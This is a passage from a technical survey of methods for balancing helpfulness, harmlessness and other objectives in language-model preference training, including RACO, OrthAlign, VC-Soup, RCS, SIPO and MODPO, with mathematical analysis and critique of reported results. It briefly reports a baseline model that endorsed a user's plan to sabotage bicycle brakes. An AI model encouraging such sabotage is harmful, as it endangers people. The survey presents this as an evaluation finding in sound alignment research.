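The margins support a narrower conclusion, because 60% of the pairs in this dataset conflict. On a conflicting pair, the two objectives swap the preferred and dispreferred summaries. Their terms are $\sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(-u)$, which always add up to 1. On an agreeing pair, the two terms are equal. Let $q$ be the average of the quality term over the conflicting pairs and $\bar s$ the average of either term over the agreeing pairs. If the held-out pairs conflict at the same rate, then

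$$m_{\mathrm{qual}} = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,\bar s, \qquad m_{\mathrm{conc}} = 0.6\,(1-q) + 0.4\,\bar s$$

$$m_{\mathrm{qual}} + m_{\mathrm{conc}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,\bar s$$

The sum does not depend on $q$, so any change a method makes on conflicting pairs raises one margin by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The sum can rise only if the model more strongly favours summaries that are both better and shorter. For example, if $\bar s$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and $q$ stays the same, each margin rises by 0.04.

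A front further out on this chart therefore reflects a higher $\bar s$. That is a real improvement, but it is not evidence that RACO resolves conflicts better, because it comes from pairs where the objectives do not conflict. An ordinary weighted sum also trains on those pairs, and a larger effective step or longer training could raise $\bar s$ too.

Another limitation of the margin is that it uses the log-probability of a whole summary, without dividing by length or subtracting the reference model's value. If a 30-token summary and a 40-token one both average −1 per token, their log-probabilities differ by 10, and $\sigma(10)$ is 0.99995. With differences this large, the margin is close to a count of correctly ordered pairs, and it tends to favour shorter summaries even before training. It also scores existing summaries, not those the trained model writes.

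A second experiment avoids these problems. Chen and colleagues trained for quality and faithfulness, then used two scoring models to judge new summaries of 2,000 posts. RACO again had the best front according to both scoring models, most clearly at unequal weights. This is better evidence that the method is useful, though it doesn't show whether conflict handling caused the gain.

### RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness

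Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails for safety training on the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They first fine-tuned the base versions on question-answering. RACO generally offered a better trade-off between scores from the dataset's reward and cost models than either baseline did.

The results were less uniform when GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, made the comparisons. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. With a weight of 0.5 or 0.2, six of its win rates were below 50%, the lowest being 43.4%, all on the Qwen base model or the instruction-tuned Gemma. The percentages all fit a test set of 83 prompts with ties counted as half, which implies a standard error of about 5.5 points. Rates between roughly 39% and 61% could be due to chance, so none of the six is a clear loss, and several of the wins are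 not clear either.

Chen and colleagues explain the lower rates by saying that RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade this judge does not favour. But a user who puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness may not favour it either. The correction can pull the model towards the objective the user cares about less, as in the example above, where it points entirely along $g_2$.

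The two sample answers published for helpfulness-weighted models favour RACO. In one prompt, a user plans to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO-trained model called this a great plan and suggested making the brakes less effective, while the RACO-trained model told the user not to do it and said it was illegal. These examples cannot show how often the models differ in this way.

RACO also has an extra setting, $c$, to tune. Chen and colleagues chose its value separately for different models, using 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. They report no comparable search for the baselines. Results on Qwen changed little between 0.35 and 0.45, although larger values made summaries somewhat better and longer. In a separate test with the same kind of margin, clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and had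 little effect near equal weights.

Vu and colleagues' study of which pairs to label gives indirect evidence of how much the update rule can do by itself, because it used RACO's rule with equal weights for every method. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B, the average reward ranged from 8.56 to 10.72, and the reward on the weaker objective from 1.58 to 6.74. With two of the four ways of choosing pairs, harmlessness improved while helpfulness fell below its starting level. So the rule does not prevent one objective from getting worse over a whole training run, and the choice of data can greatly affect the results.

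### OrthAlign: separate directions for each objective

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on one objective at a time, starting with harmlessness and then moving to helpfulness and truthfulness, and restricts how later training can change the model. Like PCGrad, it uses projection to keep updates out of certain directions, but it takes those directions from earlier training rather than from another objective's current gradient.

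After the first stage, each affected layer has a weight change $\Delta W$. OrthAlign factorises it by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the layer's output, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the change acts along each one. The first update has low rank, so it leaves most output directions nearly or entirely unused. OrthAlign puts $k$ of these unused directions into a matrix $\hat U$ and projects the next objective's gradient onto them:

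$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}} = \hat U\hat U^\top\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}$$

To choose $k$, it simulates a strong change along the last $k$ directions by raising their singular values to the average of the leading ones. It then takes the largest $k$ for which the model's reward on safety prompts changes by no more than a set tolerance.

Objectives can still interfere when their updates are perpendicular. For example, if the first loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ and training starts at $(1,0)$, the model moves along $x$ to the minimum at $(0,0)$. This leaves the $y$ direction unused, so the next objective is allowed to change $y$, but any movement along $y$ raises the first loss.

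Lin and colleagues' theory covers this case only if the first objective has little curvature in the unused directions. Their proof defines the protected directions by the curvature of a safety score, but the algorithm takes them from the weight change, and here the two sets of directions differ. The theorem as written also limits how much the score can rise, although a higher score is better and protecting safety would require a limit on how much it can fall.

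The method nevertheless preserved harmlessness well in experiments. The table shows results for a fine-tuned Llama-3 model after all three stages. The helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. Among the baselines, RS-DPO, which combines DPO with rejection sampling, had the best average.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
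| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4 |
| DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0 |
| RS-DPO | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6 |

Almost all of OrthAlign's gain over DPO is in harmlessness, the first objective and the one that the later projections protect. Across two models and two datasets, OrthAlign's average score on the three objectives was 3.0 to 5.8 points higher than the best baseline's.

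Lin and colleagues also added the projection to existing methods and trained for harmlessness and helpfulness. Adding it to DPO raised the share of harmless responses from 71.2% to 93.8% and the helpfulness win rate from 60.2% to 65.7%. The method should improve harmlessness, but the helpfulness gain is harder to explain, since the projection only restricts training on helpfulness. It may reduce overfitting in general.

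Giving helpfulness more of the unused directions reduced harmlessness. Averaged over five runs, the share of harmless responses fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% with 14 or more directions. The unused directions are therefore not entirely free of interference.

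## How can conflicts be removed from the preference data?

No gradient-combination rule can improve both objectives on a conflicting pair, but developers can change the data instead. They can drop the pair, which takes little effort but discards training signal. They can also add a dominating response, which is better than both originals on every objective. This keeps the prompt in use, but a person or model has to write a response that meets that standard.

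### Keeping only the pairs on which objectives agree

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response has a strictly higher reward than the other on every objective. In HelpSteer2, 60% of the pairs are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. For MODPO and a similar method, the paper proves that a second objective does not oppose the first one's gradient on a pair if and only if the pair is reward-consistent, which is the same sign rule as for DPO losses.

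The paper concludes that training on consistent pairs is guaranteed to improve all objectives, but the proof covers only one pair at a time. Training on a consistent pair about cooking can still change how the model answers a dangerous request.

To test the filter, the team took a Llama-3 model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. A safety classifier judged its answers to harmful requests, and GPT-4o compared its answers to ordinary requests with those of the model before any preference training.

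| Helpfulness training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| all pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness. The smaller dataset may explain part of this loss, as Xu, Tong and colleagues suggest. The discarded pairs also seem to contain much of the helpfulness signal, since training on them alone gave the highest win rate.

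### VC-Soup: scoring how far the objectives agree

A yes-or-no test treats a pair that is slightly worse on one objective like one that is much worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, use a graded score. They train a reward model for each objective and normalise its scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and other response $y_l$, they then compute

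$$\Delta_j = \tilde r_j(x,y_w) - \tilde r_j(x,y_l), \qquad \mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^n \Delta_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^n \Delta_j^2}}$$

where $\tilde r_j$ is the normalised reward on objective $j$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and $(1,1,\dots,1)$, the direction in which every objective favours $y_w$ equally. Gaps of 1 and 1 score 1, gaps of 3 and 1 score 0.89, gaps of 3 and −1 score 0.45, and gaps of 1 and −1 score 0.

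VC-Soup keeps the pairs that score at least a threshold $\tau$. With two objectives, a score above 0 guarantees only that the sum of the gaps is positive, while a score above 0.71 guarantees that both gaps are. With $n$ objectives, the score must exceed $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ to guarantee that every gap is positive, which is 0.82 for three objectives and 0.97 for fifteen. This threshold also rejects some pairs on which all the objectives agree. For example, gaps of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 score only 0.69.

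The score does not depend on the overall size of the gaps. A pair with gaps of 0.01 and 0.01 gets the maximum score of 1, even though the reward models rate its two responses almost equally. A pair with gaps of 3 and 0.5 scores only 0.81. A minimum gap size would be a natural addition.

After filtering, VC-Soup trains one DPO model per objective and averages the models' parameters in various proportions, as in rewarded soups. It then keeps the mixtures that no other mixture dominates on a validation set. The table shows how much each part contributes for LLaMA-2-7B trained on HH-RLHF with a threshold of 0.7. The scores come from public reward models.

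| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| helpfulness data, unfiltered | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| harmlessness data, unfiltered | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| both unfiltered models, merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| helpfulness data, filtered | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| harmlessness data, filtered | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| both filtered models, merged (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Filtering produced most of the improvement. It raised the helpfulness-trained model's harmlessness by 2.67 and lowered its helpfulness by only 0.28. This is a far better trade-off than in the Reward Consistency experiment, possibly because HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 in the UltraFeedback sample, so a filter can discard many and still leave plenty.

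The filter also narrowed the choice of trade-offs. The two unfiltered models are 3.99 apart on helpfulness and 3.67 apart on harmlessness, while the filtered ones are 0.85 and 0.59 apart. A user who wants the highest harmlessness can no longer get it. Xu, Wu and colleagues likewise found that raising $\tau$ pushed the front outward and made it shorter.

Their theory connects the two effects. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameter changes of the two models, $\lambda$ the share of the first in the mixture, and $L_H$ a bound on the curvature of the loss. Then, approximately,

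$$\mathcal{L}(\text{merged}) \le \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2) + \tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)L_H\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Filtering brings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ closer together, which shrinks the last term, but it also leaves less to trade off, as in Li and colleagues' low-conflict subsets.

With honesty as a third objective, VC-Soup scored 2.62 on helpfulness, 0.11 on harmlessness and 4.44 on honesty. A weighted sum of DPO losses scored 1.78, 0.46 and 2.04, so it was still better on harmlessness. VC-Soup had the highest average of the methods tested, but honesty affects that average most because its scores vary over a much wider range.

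### How many pairs survive

Consistent pairs quickly become rarer as objectives are added. If $n$ objectives ranked responses independently and without ties, they would all agree on a pair with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 50% for two objectives, 12.5% for four and 0.006% for fifteen.

Tong and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use Reward Consistency as a baseline for STAGE, their method for adding objectives one at a time. They had 15 objectives and 20,000 prompts, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. That allows 120 comparisons per prompt, or 2.4 million in all. Their version of the rule accepted ties, but strict filtering and their other sampling constraints still left fewer than 2,000 training pairs, less than one for every ten prompts. Correlations and ties helped, since only about 150 pairs would have remained if the objectives had been independent and there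 had been no ties.

They therefore replaced the filtered data with 20,000 pairs in which the preferred answer always came from Qwen3-235B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. This teaches the small model to imitate a large one, so the "RCS-adapted" scores are weak evidence of how well Reward Consistency itself works.

Filtering on even three criteria can remove most of the pairs. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), on image generation, kept only pairs in which the winning image was no worse on any of three scores, which left 101,573 of 511,840 pairs, or 20%.

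The treatment of ties can matter as much as the number of objectives. *GPDPO* (2026) examined a reinforcement-learning method that discards responses with conflicting rewards, in a tool-calling task that rewarded correctness and suitable length. Among comparisons involving at least one discarded response, 6,374 had a response that was strictly better on both rewards. Allowing a tie on one reward raised the number to 52,421. The method also discarded good answers, as 23% of the discarded responses matched the reference tool calls exactly. With three rewards, 27% did.

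A developer can also keep one of a pair's labels and drop the other, which Vu and colleagues' method allows. The method scores each possible label by multiplying two numbers: the gap between the model's current preference and the objective's predicted preference, and a measure of how much the pair's gradient direction differs from those already labelled for that objective. If the model favours response $A$ with probability 50%, and helpfulness is predicted to favour it with probability 90% and harmlessness with probability 30%, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.2. The helpfulness label then scores higher, unless earlier helpfulness labels already cover that direction.

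### Building consistent pairs from new responses

Xu, Tong and colleagues address the shortage by generating more candidates. Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), draws eight new responses to each prompt, adds the two originals and scores all ten with reward models. It discards the inconsistent pairs among the 45 possible ones and chooses the remaining pair with the largest gap. RCS measures this gap on the new objective when training adds objectives in sequence, and on the weighted sum of rewards when training covers all of them together.

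With two independent objectives, nearly every prompt would yield at least one consistent pair out of 45, but with fifteen, only about one prompt in 360 would. In the team's tests on two to four objectives, failures became rarer as the number of samples grew.

In the UltraFeedback experiment above, 84.4% of responses were harmless with RCS, and the helpfulness win rate was 71.1%. RCS kept nearly all of the helpfulness gain from the full dataset, while harmlessness fell by 6 points instead of 34.

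New responses may help even without a consistency check. A variant of RS-DPO provides a useful comparison because it also samples new responses but pairs the one with the highest average reward with the one with the lowest. The table shows results for training on both objectives together, with a mixture of safety and UltraFeedback data.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
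|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% | 63.6 |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% | 72.2 |
| RS-DPO variant | 94.0% | 70.1% | 82.0 |
| RCS | 96.3% | 77.0% | 86.7 |

The paper's main improvement of 23.07% is the 23-point difference between the first and last averages. The RS-DPO variant gained 18 of those points without a consistency rule, so most of the improvement probably comes from fresh, well-scored responses.

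An ablation on HelpSteer2 isolates the effect of the consistency condition more cleanly. Adding the condition raised the share of harmless responses from 70.0% to 84.2% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 69.6% to 62.9%, a trade-off many developers would accept. Choosing a consistent pair at random, rather than the one with the largest helpfulness gap, gave 86.7% harmless responses and a 55.0% win rate.

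The team also found that relaxing the rule by mixing in 5–10% of slightly inconsistent pairs can raise helpfulness while slightly reducing harmlessness. Above 20%, harmlessness can fall below that of other baselines.

### SIPO: writing a response that beats both originals

Unlike RCS, SIPO, the self-improvement method of Li and colleagues, requires its new winner to beat both original responses. They call such a response Pareto-optimal, but "dominating" is more accurate, because a response can beat two others and still be worse than a third.

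For two objectives, the method works as follows:

1. Train one DPO model per objective on the original labels.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate new answers to its prompt from mixtures of these models. The mixtures use Shi and colleagues' decoding method at six weightings from 0 to 1.
3. Ask the model to review each answer and suggest improvements, then have the original mixture rewrite the answer accordingly. In the safety experiments, the harmlessness model writes the reviews.
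4. Score the rewritten and unrewritten answers with six implicit reward models: the two DPO models and four parameter averages of them. Keep an answer only if all six score it above both originals. If several pass, choose the one with the highest average.
5. Pair the new answer with each original, label it as the winner on every objective, and continue training each DPO model on these pairs. An extra loss term keeps the new answer's probability from falling.

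Suppose a user writes: "I poured bleach down a blocked drain and it didn't help. What should I add?" Answer $A$ recommends an acidic drain cleaner, which may clear the pipe but gives off toxic gas when mixed with bleach. Answer $B$ declines to discuss chemicals. The helpfulness label favours $A$ and the harmlessness label favours $B$.

A mixture of the two models might first write: "Don't add anything. Call a plumber." The review asks for a reason and for something the user can do now. The rewritten answer, $C$, explains that bleach can react dangerously with other cleaners, tells the user to air the room, and suggests flushing the drain with plenty of water before trying a plunger. Suppose the two DPO models score the answers like this:

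| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| $A$: acidic cleaner | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| $B$: refusal | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| First draft | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| $C$: rewritten draft | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The first draft fails because it scores below $A$ on helpfulness. $C$ scores higher than both original answers in each column. If the averaged models give the same result, SIPO adds the pairs $C \succ A$ and $C \succ B$ for both objectives. Both objectives' gradients now favour $C$, and neither new pair requires the model to choose between a dangerous answer and a useless one.

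The four averaged models would be redundant if their rewards were exact weighted averages of the other two models' rewards, because an answer that scores higher on both objectives also scores higher on any weighted average of them. In practice, the averaged models serve as additional, imperfect checks.

### What SIPO achieved

Li and colleagues tested SIPO mainly on LLaMA-2-7B, using the PKU-SafeRLHF subset that they call BeaverTails for helpfulness and harmlessness, and HelpSteer for correctness and verbosity. On both datasets, SIPO's Pareto fronts lay well outside those of DPO soups, MODPO and DPO loss weighting. They report that on BeaverTails SIPO improved the helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average. The strongest baseline was decoding from mixtures of the DPO models, which involves no second round of training. SIPO's gain over this baseline on BeaverTails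 was mostly in helpfulness.

Replacing SIPO's filter with a random selection of rewritten answers hurt results more than removing the review and revision steps. On HelpSteer, the unfiltered version fell below plain mixture decoding at some weightings. Alpaca-7B's context is too short for the review prompts, but SIPO without revision still beat every baseline on BeaverTails with that model.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. When the team used the second round to train on the original conflicting labels, the results were the worst of all the pairings they tried. SIPO also brought no improvement when they replaced the conflicting pairs with non-conflicting ones, and it sometimes did worse than plain mixture decoding. This supports their view that the method helps by resolving conflicts. But SIPO may also have brought no improvement on non-conflicting pairs because each pair already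 contains an answer that is better on both objectives, so a new answer has less to add.

In one published example, revision barely changes the answer to a question about what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The review advises against restricting reproductive choices. The rewritten answer opens with a sentence about people's right to make those choices, then repeats the original almost word for word, including the phrase about preventing people on welfare from having kids.

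### Did the new responses really dominate?

SIPO found a passing response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples (84%) and for 369 of 582 HelpSteer samples (63%). On average, outside reward models scored the new HelpSteer responses 6% higher for correctness and 27% higher for verbosity than the originals preferred on each objective. The new BeaverTails responses scored 97% better for harmlessness but 11.75% worse for helpfulness, so at least some of them, and probably many, did not beat those originals on both objectives.

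Training on them still improved helpfulness. One reason may be that a response $C$ can be less helpful than $A$ but more helpful than $B$. The model then learns something useful about helpfulness from the pair $C \succ B$, even though the label on $C \succ A$ is wrong.

The filter's weakness is that the same models write and score the answers. Song cites evidence that language model judges favour text from their own model family, and recommends using judges from a different family. Xu, Tong and colleagues found that RCS gave better helpfulness with a separately trained reward model than with implicit rewards from DPO models.

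The formula printed in the SIPO paper would make this bias worse, because it leaves the reference model out of DPO's implicit reward. Suppose an original answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a new answer of the same length averages −0.6 because the model wrote it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new answer scores 4 points higher even if its content is no better. The published formula may be a misprint, and the code may include the missing term.

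### When no dominating response exists

Some conflicts can't be removed this way. If one objective rewards longer answers and another rewards shorter ones, an answer that beats both originals would have to be longer than the longer one and shorter than the shorter one. For the request for a methamphetamine recipe, a safe answer can't be more helpful than the recipe if annotators judge helpfulness separately from harm. In other cases a better answer exists, but the model can't write it.

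SIPO leaves such prompts out of its second round. Its first-round models have already trained on the opposing labels, so the final mixture's answers to these prompts still depend on the user's weights. Dropping the prompts from the first round as well would remove the conflict from the data, but leave the model with no guidance where the objectives really conflict.

Generating more candidates helps find a dominating response if one exists, but because scoring is imperfect, it also raises the chance that a flawed candidate passes the filter. Suppose no answer to a prompt dominates, but each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. With six answers and six rewritten versions, at least one would pass 46% of the time if the errors were independent. Both models would then be trained to treat a flawed compromise as better on every objective.

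Li and colleagues describe an alternative that they have not tested. The model could write two responses, one that beats $A$ on helpfulness and another that beats $B$ on harmlessness, instead of a single response that beats both originals. This would give the model a better example for each objective. Training on the two could still change the model in conflicting ways, so developers would have to choose weights for them.

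## When does combining gradients differ from combining rewards?

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, combining gradients is equivalent to combining rewards. Adding the objectives' gradients with certain coefficients gives the same update as adding their rewards with those coefficients and taking the gradient of the sum. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad are then ways of choosing new reward weights at every step. Practical training algorithms break this equivalence in a few places. On preference pairs, combining gradients amounts to combining labels, which can give a very different result from combining rewards.

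### The identity

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the policy's average reward on objective $i$. Its policy gradient is

$$\nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the average is over responses sampled from the policy. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so for any coefficients $\alpha_i$

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i r_i(x,y)\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

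The right-hand side is the policy gradient for the single reward $\sum_i\alpha_i r_i$. Lu and colleagues prove the same result for REINFORCE when rewards arrive at several points in a response. Subtracting a group's average reward doesn't affect the identity, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

All three rules produce combinations with non-negative coefficients. MGDA requires this, PCGrad's projections only ever add positive multiples of other gradients, and CAGrad adds a non-negative combination to the average. For two conflicting gradients, Fang and colleagues write PCGrad's coefficients as

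$$\alpha_i = 1 - \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_i\|^2}$$

so the objective with the shorter gradient gets the larger coefficient.

The table gives the coefficients for the running example, $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. The last column applies them to a response whose reward is 2 above average on objective 1 and 1 below average on objective 2.

| Rule | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | Combined reward, relative to average |
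|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | 0.50 | 1.06 | −0.06 |
| PCGrad | 1.25 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.23 | 0.77 | −0.31 |

Equal weights make this response more likely, while all three rules make it less likely. Training on $1.25\,r_1 + 3\,r_2$ for this one step would give exactly PCGrad's update.

The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so if each reward includes its own KL penalty, combining the gradients can change the penalty's weight. In this example, PCGrad would multiply the penalty by 4.25, while a plain sum would multiply it by 2. Fang and colleagues avoid this by adding the penalty's gradient once, after combining the other gradients.

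The identity holds for each step separately. The rules compute new coefficients from each batch, so training may follow a path that no fixed reward would produce.

### Where the identity breaks

A gradient-combination rule of this kind always reweights the objectives' losses, but this is equivalent to reweighting their rewards only if each loss gradient is linear in its reward. Several common techniques make the gradient non-linear.

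Normalisation can make combining gradients differ from combining rewards. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the total reward across each prompt's responses, which depends on the weights. Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each. The responses to the first prompt differ by 1 on objective 1 only, and the responses to the second differ by 1 on objective 2 only. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a plain policy gradient counts the first difference four times as much as the second. GRPO on the weighted total gives advantages of ±0.71 on both prompts, so the weights have no effect. If GRPO instead computes advantages separately for each objective and training then combines the gradients, the four-to-one ratio remains. GDPO gives the same ratio because it normalises each reward before applying the weights. Algorithms that skip the division don't have this problem. Liu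 and colleagues, who developed GDPO, give Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples.

Combining gradients can differ from combining rewards because of PPO's clipping. PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the response. With a clip range of 0.2, a token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and $\rho$ is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and $\rho$ is below 0.8. Suppose a token has $\rho=1.3$ and advantages of 2 and −1 for two objectives. If each objective has its own clipped loss, the first contributes no gradient and the second lowers the token's probability. If the rewards are added first, the advantage is 1 and the token contributes no gradient.

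Clipping has no effect on the first update after the policy generates a batch, because every ratio is then 1. In the ORPG experiments, Fang and colleagues made four updates per batch for helpfulness and safety and eight for mathematics, so clipping could have an effect in most updates. Lu and colleagues set the clipping range to 100, which effectively turned clipping off, and report that this also improved their results. PAMA replaces each objective's negative advantages with zero, so combining gradients differs from combining rewards even on the first update. For example, advantages of 2 and −1 count as 2 if training handles them separately, but as 1 if it adds them first.

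PPO's value model, or critic, predicts the expected reward, and the advantage measures how far a response's reward exceeds that prediction. With perfect critics, the weighted sum of separate predictions would equal a single critic's prediction for the weighted total, but the single critic must relearn that total when the weights change. Suppose the expected rewards are 1 and 3, and the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total rises from 2 to 2.6, but the single critic still predicts 2, so it overestimates every advantage by 0.6 until it has learned the new total. Separate critics give 2.6 immediately. PAMA, by He and Maghsudi, uses separate critics, with one small prediction network per reward on top of the language model.

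**Layers and subspaces.** A reward has the same weight in every layer of the network, so no reweighting of the rewards can reproduce the update of a rule that computes different coefficients for different layers. The same applies to OrthAlign, which restricts an update to chosen directions. By contrast, Lu and colleagues compute their weights from the gradients of the middle layers but apply those weights to the rewards as a whole, so the step is still an ordinary policy update.

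The identity still holds with Adam, because Adam acts after the combination. Two methods that pass Adam the same sequence of vectors get the same updates, whether they combined gradients or rewards.

### Rewards that no gradient weights can reproduce

Reward-side methods can make one reward conditional on another as well as reweight them. Liu and colleagues did this when they counted a length reward only for correct answers. Suppose accuracy and brevity are each 0 or 1, and brevity counts only for correct answers. A correct short answer then earns 2, a correct long answer earns 1 and any wrong answer earns 0. No weighted sum of the two rewards can match these totals, because scoring short and long wrong answers equally requires a weight of 0 on brevity, which makes short and long correct answers score equally too. A gradient-combination rule that starts from the two original rewards has the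 same limit, unless the developer supplies the conditional reward as one of the objectives.

Advantage-based methods such as PAMA and PLC can also weight the objectives differently for each token, whereas MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad use one coefficient per objective for the whole batch.

### What still differs in practice

Even where the identity holds, gradient-combination rules use information that rewards alone don't provide. Suppose each response to a prompt had its own adjustable parameter, its logit. The inner product of two objectives' gradients would then be

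$$g_1^\top g_2 = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)^2\,\big(r_1(x,y)-\bar r_1\big)\big(r_2(x,y)-\bar r_2\big)$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward. This resembles a covariance, and a developer could estimate it from the rewards and the responses' probabilities. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. The gradients capture this interference and the rewards don't.

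Information about the gradients is useful only when it changes their weights. When Fang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness with PCGrad, they recorded no gradient conflicts, so both weights were always 1 and the method was identical to a plain sum. PCGrad scored 5.21 and 6.71 and the plain sum scored 5.19 and 6.70, so the small differences must be noise.

Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes more time, and also more memory unless training uses a method like Quinton and Rey's that avoids storing every gradient. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so four take 56 GB.

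Separate gradients add less to total training time in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the objectives share the sampled responses. In ORPG's mathematics run on eight H200 GPUs, a step took 789 seconds on average, including 211 seconds to generate responses and 474 to update the policy. If a single-reward update took half as long, the whole step would take about 550 seconds. On that rough assumption, the separate gradients lengthened training by around 40%.

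A developer using a fixed weighted sum chooses the trade-off between objectives before training. With MGDA or PCGrad, the trade-off depends on the lengths and angles of the gradients during training, so the developer learns what it is only afterwards. Lu and colleagues designed their gradient-based weighting for cases where nobody has specified any weights.

Suppose a policy can give only responses $A$ and $B$, and $A$ leads by 4 on objective 1 but trails by 0.5 on objective 2. With equal weights, $A$ has a combined lead of 1.75, so training favours it. MGDA gives the objectives weights of 1/9 and 8/9, which reduce this lead to zero, so the policy doesn't change. The identity still holds, but MGDA's weights cancel the difference in strength between the two preferences.

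### Mixing rewards and mixing labels

Under DPO, the strength of a preference is missing from the start. On a pair with responses $A$ and $B$, objective $i$'s gradient is $(\sigma(z)-Y_i)\nabla z$, where $z$ is $A$'s lead in implicit reward and $Y_i$ is 1 if the objective prefers $A$ and 0 if it prefers $B$. Adding these gradients with coefficients $\alpha_i$ gives

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\big(\sigma(z)-Y_i\big)\nabla z = \Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\Big)\big(\sigma(z)-\bar Y\big)\nabla z, \qquad \bar Y = \frac{\sum_i\alpha_i Y_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

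This is the gradient for a single averaged label, $\bar Y$. A gradient-combination rule can change each label's weight, but the formula does not include the size of each objective's preference.

The table compares three ways of mixing the objectives with equal weights for the same two responses. The last column shows how many times larger the ratio of $A$'s probability to $B$'s would be than under the reference model, with $\beta=0.1$.

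| What training mixes | Probability of preferring $A$ | Log-odds | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 85% | 1.75 | about 40 million |
| Bradley–Terry probabilities | 68% | 0.75 | about 1,900 |
| Hard labels | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Mixing rewards averages the leads of 4 and −0.5, while mixing probabilities averages the corresponding 98% and 38%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a larger lead on objective 1 adds little to the average probability. If $A$ led by 8 on that objective, the log-odds would rise to 3.75 with mixed rewards but only to 0.79 with mixed probabilities.

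Weighted DPO can behave in either of the last two ways. If each objective has one label per pair, the labels cancel on this pair. If many people label the pair, the average label approaches the average probability. Labels on similar pairs can have a similar effect, because the model generalises between them.

### MODPO: adding reward margins

MODPO, by Zhou and colleagues, takes labels from one objective and rewards from the others. If objective 1 supplies the labels, the loss is

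$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big(z - \sum_{j\ge2} w_j\big[r_j(x,y_w)-r_j(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the gap in implicit reward between the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$. The sum is the margin, the part of the gap that should come from the other objectives. The loss subtracts this margin from $z$ and fits the remainder to objective 1's labels.

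In the example, objective 2 contributes a margin of −0.25. If labellers prefer $A$ on objective 1 with probability $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%, the loss is smallest when $(z+0.25)/0.5 = 4$. This gives $z=1.75$, the same value that mixing the rewards gives.

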